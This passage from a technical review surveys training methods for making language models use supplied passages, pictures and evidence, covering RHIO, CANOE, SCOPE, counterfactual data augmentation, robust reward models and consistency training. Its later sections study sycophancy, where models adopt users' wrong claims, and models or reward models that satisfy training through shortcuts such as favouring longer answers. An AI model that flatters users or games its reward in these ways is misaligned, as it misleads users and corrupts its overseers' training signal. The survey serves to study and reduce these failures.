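GPT-4o scored 82.3% on the same test. Most of RHIO's gain came from training, and the gain depended on how the unfaithful answers were made. When Huang and colleagues made them by swapping names in correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 73.4%, hardly better than when it was trained on faithful answers alone. A model writing a long answer rarely makes this kind of error, so training on such examples probably teaches it little.

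The evidence on whether RHIO makes answers less complete is mixed. On one dataset, the share of reference claims that the 7-billion-parameter model included fell from 47.9% to 42.1% with RHIO. However, human raters gave the 13-billion-parameter version 3.8 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.2 for supervised training.

### Rewarding answers that come from the passage

CANOE, a method by Si and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions and has no contrast term. It relies on the data to make the model need to read the passage. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some are mixed with unrelated passages, and some contain a false fact, so that a model answering from memory gets no reward for correctness. Replacing the passages that contain false facts with factual ones lowered average accuracy on short-answer tests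 from 73.1% to 67.8%.

Ordinary GRPO caused a different problem, because the model learned to copy fragments of the passage even when asked for a full answer. Its long answers scored 23.5 for quality, compared with 79.7 for the complete method. CANOE therefore asks for a long answer followed by a short one, and checks the short answer against the known solution. To check the long answer, it replaces the passage with that answer and tests whether the model can still produce the correct short answer. This resembles the "hold" test in *SelfCite*, but uses the model's own text instead of the cited sentences.

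The check covers only the information needed for the short answer, so "Super Mario originated from Japan in 1850" would pass if the question asks for his country of origin. If the fact is well known, the model could also answer "Japan" from memory, even if the long answer is useless. Passages with false facts make that less likely.

Llama-3-8B's average performance across 11 tasks rose from 57.4% to 73.6%, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline gain is larger, at 22.6 points, but it scores most of the short-answer tasks by exact match, which also improves when a model learns to answer in a few words. On questions with true passages, for example, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 59.3% to 84.9%.

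In the same comparison, Context-DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 52.0% to 37.5% on FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with false passages. CANOE raised it to 74.6%. Context-DPO's training pairs all concern chains of facts about named entities, and what the model learned from them apparently didn't carry over to FaithEval's format.

### Answers without a passage

A model that always has a passage during training may get less practice at recalling facts without one. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) tested this with supervised training that places relevant text before each response and computes the loss only on the response. On 11 datasets that supply a passage, this method raised three models' average accuracy by 3.8 to 6.3 points over standard instruction tuning. Without a passage, their accuracy was about the same as with standard tuning, or lower.

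The paper's explanation is that the passage makes recall unnecessary, so the model gradually forgets what it knew. A version trained with the loss also computed on the passage did better when given no passage, which supports this. But that version had also learned to write such passages, so it may have recalled facts by writing them out first. The paper suggests switching between two models depending on whether a passage is available.

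Not every method has this drawback. When Bi and colleagues tested their models without passages on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, scores changed by at most about two points. Si and colleagues also found that CANOE preserved accuracy on questions without a passage. DPO and GRPO usually keep a model close to its starting point, which might explain the difference, but nobody has compared the three methods on the same data. These tests also don't measure how the models respond to a wrong passage.

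### When the passage is wrong

A model trained to follow any passage will also follow a false one, and the conflict tests above count this as success. On Natural Questions with swapped answers, Context-DPO raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B gave the false answer from 60.7% to 98.4%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of FaithEval's questions correctly without a passage, but when given a false passage, it gave that passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. Si and colleagues treat the 47.5% figure as a weakness, but a user searching the web might prefer a model that often rejects false passages.

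Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task. A model summarizing a contract, a novel or a patient's record should report what the text contains. A model should also follow a recent document that corrects outdated information it learned in training. But retrieved web pages can be wrong, so the model needs to weigh them against other information.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that measures whether models resist wrong hints and use correct ones. It presents each of 1,000 problems in four versions, with no added text, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. One problem asks which pack is the best value: 8 items for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. According to the misleading hint, a solutions document marks the pack of 3 as the best value, while according to the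 correct hint, it marks the pack of 24.

After a misleading hint, GPT-5.5 failed 10.5% of the problems it solved without added text, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 25.5% when the hint looked like a retrieved document and zero when it was presented as the user's belief.

Their training method, SCOPE, starts with problems that a model solves by itself but gets wrong after a misleading hint. The correct solution becomes the preferred response and the misled one the rejected response. SCOPE then applies ordinary DPO to this same pair under all four conditions, in equal proportions. Sun and colleagues compared it with DPO on misleading hints only and with a warning in the prompt that the added text may be unreliable:

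| Model and method | No added text | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| Warning only | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Warning only | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
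| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama scored 56.4% when given correct hints. A model that ignored hints would have scored about 71%, the same as without any. Llama therefore seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint suggested, since that answer was always wrong in its training data.

SCOPE prevented this, but it resisted misleading hints only slightly better than the warning in the prompt, which required no training. The warning did slightly lower accuracy with no hint and with correct hints. Each result comes from a single training run.

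The loss does not directly penalize a model for ignoring all context, although Sun and colleagues say that the balanced data does. The preferred response is the same under all four conditions, and for Qwen3-4B, 1,311 of the 1,393 preferred responses were solutions the model had written without any hint. A model could therefore lower the loss in every condition by solving the problem and ignoring the added text. The trained models still benefited from correct hints. Llama scored 8.0 points higher with them than without added text, compared with 9.0 points higher before training. SCOPE therefore preserved the models' existing tendency to use correct hints, but there is little evidence that it strengthened that tendency.

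### False passages shown as images

Lee and colleagues tested training against false evidence presented either as text or as a picture of text. They gave each model two false passages, one in each form, that supported different answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to follow whichever passage came last.

They then trained it with DPO on 1,834 questions from NQ-Swap, each with a false passage shown as an image. The preferred response was the original fact and the rejected one was the passage's answer, the reverse of Context-DPO. They measured the balance between the two forms as

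gap = 100 · (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

where each rate is how often the model follows the passage in that form. A gap of zero means that it follows both equally often.

| Order of passages | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | +68.5 | +65.6 |
| Image, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |

DPO made the image slightly less dominant when the image came last, but it made the text more dominant when the text came last, raising the text's share from 84% to 94% of the cases in which the model followed either passage. Every false passage in training was an image, so the model may have learned to distrust images without becoming more careful about false text. Overall, the rate at which the model followed the false image fell only from 41.1% to 38.2%.

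Supervised fine-tuning worked better than DPO. It reduced the gap from +73.8 to +52.0 when the image came last and left it almost unchanged, at −67.1, when the image came first. When given a single passage as an image, the model followed false passages less often (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and true ones slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). This is modest evidence that training can make a model better at distinguishing true passages from false ones, rather than only changing how often it follows them. However, the supervised run also included 786 examples of images that contradicted a written claim, so the difference from DPO may come from the data.

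### Following a passage and weighing it

Weighing a passage means combining it with what the model already believes, according to how reliable each is. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that Moore was British and a 1% chance that he was American. A source that is right 90% of the time calls him American. If its errors are spread evenly over ten other countries, it would do so with a probability of 0.9 if he was American and 0.01 if he was British. Multiplying by the model's initial beliefs gives

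American: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0090

British: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

The two answers are almost equally likely. If the source is right 99% of the time, "American" becomes about ten times as likely as "British". If it is right 70% of the time, "British" is about four times as likely. The same sentence should therefore lead to different answers depending on how reliable its source is.

None of the training objectives above requires this kind of judgment. Each has a simpler rule that would satisfy it:

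| Training | A rule that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Context-DPO and CANOE | Give the passage's answer |
| RHIO | Write only what the documents support |
| Merlin–Arthur | Give the passage's answer, or abstain if it has none |
| SCOPE | Solve the problem without the added text |
| DPO by Lee and colleagues | Give the remembered fact |

The methods in the first three rows train a model to follow its documents, and those in the last two train it to resist them. *SelfCite* isn't in the table because it trains a model to choose citations rather than answers.

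To train a model to weigh a passage against its own memory, a dataset would need cases where the passage is right and the memory is wrong, and cases where the reverse is true. It would also need clues to tell them apart, such as the source, the date or agreement with other documents. SCOPE deliberately leaves out such clues by matching correct and misleading hints in style, type of source and apparent confidence, so the model can recognize a bad hint only by working out the answer itself. That is possible when the task is to compare prices per item, but not when the answer is a fact the model can only look up.

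## Counterfactual examples for classifiers and reward models

Before preference methods used symmetric pairs, researchers first built them for classifiers, which assign a label to an input instead of writing a response. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and vice versa. They then trained classifiers on both the originals and the edits, a technique known as counterfactual data augmentation.

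### Editing a text until its label flips

The editors had to change each review so that the opposite label fit, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Editors spent about five minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it. The final dataset has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version.

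The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews for a simple linear model, which looks only at which words occur, and for BERT, an early pretrained language model:

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
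| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model trained only on unedited reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because the amount of data is the same. Using edits for half of the data lowered the two models' accuracy on unedited reviews by 1.4 and 1.7 points and raised it on edited reviews by 33 and 9 points. The edited test reviews came from the same pool of editors as the training edits, which probably helped. But BERT also improved on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

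Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise is the evidence, so a model that sees only the hypothesis is a blind baseline. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, such a model was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones lowered its accuracy to 44.0%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels depending on the premise.

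BERT, which was given both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises. On ordinary pairs it fell from 77.8% to 73.5%, a larger drop than on the film reviews.

### Why an unchanged word loses its value

In the original reviews, "horror" tended to occur in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and the linear model used both words as clues. Four short reviews show how the edits remove them:

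| Review | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "An awful horror film" | Original | Negative |
| "A wonderful horror film" | Edited | Positive |
| "A wonderful romantic film" | Original | Positive |
| "An awful romantic film" | Edited | Negative |

In the two originals, "horror" predicts the negative label as well as "awful" does, so a model could learn either. In all four reviews, "horror" occurs once with each label. If a model uses only this word and gives it a weight w toward "negative", its loss on the two horror reviews is

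loss = −log σ(w) − log σ(−w)

This is smallest when w is zero. A feature that stays the same while the label flips can't predict the label, for the same reason that a general preference for "green" can't lower SymMPO's pair loss. The editors left "horror" unchanged because it doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film, so they didn't need to know that it was a misleading clue.

A model that can recognize edited text could still use "horror" as a cue, treating it as a negative sign in originals and a positive sign in edits. BERT learned to distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits leave detectable traces. The gains on Amazon and Yelp suggest that the sentiment classifiers didn't depend much on these traces.

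### Masked objects in visual question answering

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) automated counterfactual edits to pictures. For each training question, the program estimates which objects contribute most to the correct answer and masks them. If the question asks for the color of a man's tie, the program hides the tie and changes the target from "green" to "not green". It changes the target only if the model can find the correct answer from the selected objects alone, which suggests that they contain the evidence. The program can also mask the decisive word in the question, such as "tie".

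The main test was VQA-CP v2, a dataset built so that the common answers differ between training and test questions. Adding the masked examples to LMH, a method that trains a model alongside a question-only one to discourage guessing, raised accuracy from 52.45% to 58.95%. Adding them to a model without such a method raised it only from 39.68% to 41.16%. On VQA v2, where the training and test answers have similar distributions, the examples lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%.

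The scores by type of question suggest that the masked examples partly changed the balance between "yes" and "no":

| Question type | VQA-CP v2, before and after | VQA v2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 69.81 → 84.37 | 77.85 → 73.25 |
| Number | 44.46 → 49.42 | 40.03 → 39.77 |
| Other | 45.54 → 48.21 | 55.04 → 55.11 |

If the model had simply become better at using pictures, we would expect larger gains on the "other" questions, which include those about colors. With a different base method, masking objects raised yes/no accuracy from 41.96% to 74.98% but slightly lowered accuracy on "other" questions. However, an automatic score for how closely the most influential object relates to the question and answer rose from 29.67 to 33.43, which is some evidence of better grounding.

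### Comparison with ordinary examples

Edited examples and new ordinary examples both add information to a dataset. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the two in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using Kaushik and colleagues' inference pairs. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, separately on 1,700 original pairs, on those pairs plus their edits (8,300 in total), and on 8,300 ordinary pairs. They tested each version on MNLI, a collection of inference pairs from other kinds of writing.

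Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the result was no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that the augmented set was less varied, since an edited sentence repeats most of the original. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if people need about as long to edit an example as to write one.

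### Features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" contradict the premise by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

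If all the editors change verbs, the number words stay the same while the label flips. The model then learns to ignore numbers for the same reason it learns to ignore "horror", even though numbers matter. The method can't distinguish a misleading feature from a relevant one that nobody edited.

Joshi and He proved that counterfactual augmentation can be worse than no augmentation when the edits miss some of the relevant features. Their proof uses a linear model in which the relevant and misleading features are equally strong overall. In that model, augmentation increases the error on new data if the edits cover less than about 77% of the relevant features' squared strength. The exact threshold depends on those assumptions.

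They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference pairs at a time, with a single kind of edit in each training set, and tested it on several kinds:

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Number changes | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

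Training on word swaps or insertions improved accuracy on the same kind of edit but reduced it on the other kinds shown. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, carried over better to other kinds of edit.

The results were more encouraging on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, which is closer to the document tasks in the previous section. When 683 of the 9,427 training examples involved word swaps, accuracy rose on all five kinds of edit tested. On number changes, for example, it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%, so training on one kind of edit can improve accuracy on another.

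Edits can also strengthen a misleading clue. People often create a contradiction by adding "not" or "no", so the edited inference data linked these words to contradictions even more closely than the original data did. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness on a test with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added to each hypothesis.

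More varied edits seem to help. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes to film reviews. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification and in some settings worked better than training on edits written by people. The smallest edit is therefore not always the best training example, although larger edits also give a model more irrelevant differences to learn from.

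### Lessons for edited images and documents

The same gaps can arise when a program edits pictures. Few of Deng and colleagues' edits changed a relation between objects, and relation scores mostly fell after training. Context-DPO used only false facts about named entities, and its gains didn't carry over to FaithEval. Both results fit Joshi and He's explanation, though neither experiment tested it directly.

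The problem may be milder for models that write responses. A classifier has one label for the whole input, so every unedited feature appears irrelevant to that label. When a response model is asked about the color of a banana, the question concerns only the color, and the model can still learn from other questions that position matters. But if no edit changes a position, the input contrast doesn't teach the model to check positions.

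A developer can reduce this risk by counting the kinds of change in a dataset as well as the number of pairs. For pictures, the kinds of change might include objects, colors, quantities, positions and text. For documents, they might include names, dates, amounts, negations and who did what to whom.

Training on edited images can improve a model's performance on ordinary data. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) added 20,892 synthetic examples to the training data of models that match images with captions, and the models did better on ordinary COCO pictures. Keeping only the examples that people had labeled correctly gave similar results on other datasets, so a moderate number of false labels did little harm there.

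### Edits that should change nothing

All the edits so far flip the label, which trains the model to change its answer when the evidence changes (sensitivity). Other edits preserve the label, which trains the model to keep its answer when something irrelevant changes (invariance). If a program paints the green banana yellow, the answer to a question about the banana's color should change, but it should stay the same if the program paints the table instead.

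A model needs both invariance and sensitivity because each has a trivial solution on its own. A model that always outputs "green" is perfectly invariant, and one that changes its answer whenever it detects an edit passes any sensitivity test that checks only whether the answer changed. A model may learn the second strategy if every edit in training flips the label.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) makes both kinds of edit to the same document. Removing necessary information changes the correct verdict on a claim, for example from "supported" to "not enough information", while adding an irrelevant sentence does not. A model that ignores the document fails the first case, and one that reacts to any edit fails the second. CPPO's loss applies the same principle by combining mild and severe changes to a picture.

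Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave invariance a formal definition. Let Z be a feature that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. Their condition, called counterfactual invariance, is that changing Z alone never changes the output of a predictor f:

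f( X(z) ) = f( X(z′) ) for all values z and z′

Checking this directly requires edited inputs, which are hard to make when the edit must change something like the tone of a review. Veitch and colleagues instead penalize differences in a model's predictions between groups in ordinary data, such as reviews of horror films and reviews of romantic films. The choice of groups to compare depends on the causal relationships in the data.

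Suppose a program predicts a review's star rating from its text. The reviewer's opinion causes the text. If horror films in the dataset get lower ratings, even a perfect predictor would give them lower scores on average, so a penalty that forces the averages to match would make it less accurate. The penalty should compare only films with the same true rating.

The case is different if the program predicts how many readers will find a review helpful, because the text causes the votes. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers also vote more generously. The type of product then links cheerfulness to votes, and the penalty should make predictions independent of cheerfulness across all reviews.

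In one test, Veitch and colleagues added meaningless marks, correlated with the rating, to the words "the" and "a". With the right penalty, switching the marks changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. On real product reviews, the wrong penalty made one model more sensitive to the irrelevant feature. Both penalties constrain only groups of predictions, so a model can satisfy them and still react to an irrelevant change in a particular input. Edited pairs can reveal such cases directly.

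### Reward models and irrelevant features

Many developers train a language model with the help of a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses that people or other models have compared. With r(x, y) as the score for a response y to a prompt x, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A reward model can lower this loss without using the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, always choosing the longer response gives 80% accuracy. A language model trained on those rewards may then learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

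Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, addressed this by adding responses written for other prompts:

| Responses compared | Label |
|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | The original preference |
| One written for this prompt | That one wins |
| Neither written for this prompt | Tie |

A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question now loses to an answer to the right one, and two answers to the wrong question tie whatever their length. With Gemma-2-9b-it as the base, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. When each reward model was used to train a language model with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, rose from 33.46% to 52.49%.

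Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to prove that the added examples remove the influence of irrelevant features. The original pairs are still in the training set, and the longer response is still preferred in most of them. A reward model could first check whether both responses are on topic and then choose the longer one. Responses to other prompts are also easy to reject, as random photographs are in image training.

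*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, which adds harder comparisons to a reward model's training data. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Because these edits change which answer should be preferred, they train the reward model to be sensitive to those qualities.

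To teach invariance, CROME presents the same pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If the clearer version of an answer is also longer, the unrelated question makes clarity irrelevant but leaves the difference in length, so the tie teaches the reward model not to reward length. As with RRM, the reward model could learn to ignore length only when answers are off topic. The rewritten pairs reduce that risk only if length doesn't usually increase with quality.

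CROME improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the effect of irrelevant features and CROME as strengthening the effect of relevant ones. CROME's ties are also meant to weaken the effect of irrelevant features.

### Reversing the preference

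A reward model may also fail to account for the context that determines which response is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces a dataset in which every preference reverses when the context changes. In one example, the two responses are essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay that emphasizes nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the one that emphasizes economics is better for a student preparing for a business competition.

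Each example is a symmetric pair for a reward model. The two responses stay the same and the context determines which one is better, so a model that ignores the context can't exceed 50% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time in a small check.

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these examples and some general preference data. The table shows its accuracy when the context states a criterion and when it describes a situation:

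| Reward model | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The training and test examples came from the same process, so some of the gain may be specific to this format. On a separate dataset of system prompts, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%, which is better evidence that the model had learned to use context.

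In a harsher test, the model was instructed to give bad responses high ratings. On real chatbot conversations, a model that followed this instruction would usually disagree with people about which response was better. Agreement fell from 64.8% before fine-tuning to 51.8% after, so the model had stopped applying its usual preference but hadn't learned to reverse it. The reversal worked better on another dataset, where agreement fell from 50.5% to 29.3%.

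### Reward models that don't need the picture

Reward models for vision-language models receive an image as well as text, but they can learn to judge from the text alone. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new examples from the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the other two.

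Li and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy within the same dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. On the POVID data, the text-only model was right 99.5% of the time. The errors that GPT-4V had inserted into the rejected responses often added details that the question hadn't asked for, which a reward model could recognize without the image. Text-only accuracy stayed high when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, so differences in length didn't explain it.

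Reward models trained with images still learned the shortcut. Li and colleagues split examples from other datasets by whether the text-only models judged them correctly. The ordinary reward models, which had access to the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only models got wrong.

Their correction trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one. Each example's loss in the main model gets the weight

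weight = text-only loss / ( main loss + text-only loss )

The weight is 0.25 when the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 and the main model has a loss of 0.3, but it rises to 0.8 when those losses are 2.0 and 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the text isn't enough. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within the same dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so using the reward model takes no more compute than before.

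The corrected reward models also chose better answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, and a reward model picked one. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4. Selection by the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections, lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the corrected version raised it to 44.5. With the other two training datasets, the ordinary reward models already raised the score, and the correction added about one point or less.

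Reweighting can only emphasize examples that a dataset already contains. In data like POVID, where a model can identify almost every preferred response from the text alone, few examples require the picture. Symmetric pairs could add more examples that do, since the same response would be preferred with one picture and rejected with the other.

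## Sycophancy and the user's stated opinion

An input contrast rewards a model for depending on whatever differs between two inputs. If a user says "I'd say it's brown" about a green banana, that remark is also part of the input, and a model that repeats "brown" depends on its input just as much as one that uses the picture. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Input | "green" | "yellow" | "brown" |
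|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and remark | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Remark only | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Picture only | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the altered input lacks both the picture and the remark, the contrast is 2.1 for "green" and 2.3 for "brown", so the answer copied from the user scores higher. Removing only the picture gives a better signal, 3.0 for "green" and −0.5 for "brown", but the model still answers "brown" when it has both the picture and the remark. If the training data contain no user opinions, the loss never covers this case.

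Sycophancy shows up in a comparison that removes only the remark:

opinion contrast = log p(y | picture, remark) − log p(y | picture)

This is −0.8 for "green" and 3.2 for "brown". Training against sycophancy has to bring the opinion contrast close to zero while keeping the picture contrast large. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the answer should be counterfactually invariant to the opinion.

### Changing the evidence and the opinion separately

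He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, built a benchmark called CoPE-Bench that varies the evidence and the opinion independently. One question asks when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. Without any added text, the model correctly answers 1995. The benchmark can add a passage edited to support 1987, a remark that the user's professor said 2010, or both. These are the desired answers:

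| | No opinion | The user's professor said 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 1995 | 1995 |
| Passage supporting 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |

The desired answer depends on the passage, not on the professor. Because the three dates differ, a wrong answer to the combined prompt shows how the model failed. A model that answers 2010, as Qwen3.8-27B did, has followed the user, and one that answers 1995 has ignored the passage.

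On the questions it could answer without added text, Qwen3.5-9B adopted the user's wrong claim 26.4% of the time when there was no passage, and the passage's answer 57.1% of the time when there was no claim. When given both, it adopted the passage's answer on 44.0% of questions, repeated the user's answer on 22.5%, and kept its original answer on 25.8%, so sycophancy was about as common as ignoring the added text.

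Two further conditions act as controls. The user endorses the correct answer in one, and the passage supports it in the other. These controls detect models that have learned to contradict whatever they are told. However, as in other knowledge-conflict tests, a model could get a perfect score by trusting every passage, including false ones.

### Training a model to disregard the opinion

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that larger size and instruction tuning both made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic. The models would even agree with a user's false sums that they otherwise identified as wrong. To reduce this, Wei and colleagues trained the models on synthetic data in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the correct answer. Following the opinion in this data helps as often as it hurts, so a model does best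 by ignoring it, just as the sentiment classifiers learned to ignore "horror" in film reviews.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a method that needs no correct answers. The model first responds to a plain question. Training then teaches it to give the same response, y₀, when the prompt also contains something that might bias it, such as the user's opinion:

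loss = −log p(y₀ | question with opinion)

An evidence contrast trains a model to respond differently to two inputs, but when the inputs differ only in the user's stated opinion, the model learns to respond the same way to both. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo this way on one kind of bias reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for kinds of bias that were not in the training data.

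Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied this to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added remarks such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" to multiple-choice questions to which A was the wrong answer. They also tried matching the model's internal activations, h, instead of its responses:

loss = average of ‖ h(question with opinion) − h₀(question without opinion) ‖²

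Here h₀ comes from the original model, and the average covers all layers and the text that both prompts share at the end. An experiment without training had suggested this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the same question with the user's opinion added, and the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%.

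A third method used DPO, with the response to the plain question as the preferred response and the response to the question with the opinion as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | Before | Matching responses | Matching activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
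| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Training models to match responses changed their accuracy on the plain questions by less than two points. But it made the strongest model only 3.2 points more resistant to sycophancy, and that model's gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini clearly more sycophantic.

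The main weakness is that the user suggested a wrong answer in every training prompt and sycophancy test. A model could do well by avoiding whatever the user suggests, which Llama-3.2-3B seemed to learn from misleading hints. Randomizing the user's opinion rules out this shortcut. Irpan and colleagues also warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and the sycophancy tests contain no new evidence that should change an answer.

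### Models that stop updating

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, measured both sides of the problem with puzzles that have two possible answers and a known correct probability for each. How far a user's remark should move the model depends on how often that user is right, as with the sources on Bobby Moore's citizenship. With two possible answers, a remark from someone who is right only half the time carries no information and is mere pressure, but the same remark from someone who is right more often is evidence.

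Qwen2.5-7B barely made this distinction. Contradiction by an expert changed its answer 60% of the time, while contradiction by a user described as no better than chance changed it 54% of the time. Yang and Yeung then compared several remedies:

| Method | Resists pressure (%) | Updates on evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning on resistance only | 100 | 1 |
| Steering activations in a fixed direction | 53 | 57 |
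| Copying activations from a prompt without the pressure | 100 | 100 |
| A trained module that approximates the copying | 73 | 97 |

The model fine-tuned only to resist pressure kept its answer both under forms of pressure that were not in its training data and when it received good evidence. Its original answer had been right in every training example, so it could satisfy the loss by never changing its answer. A test that measured only sycophancy would have given this model a perfect score.

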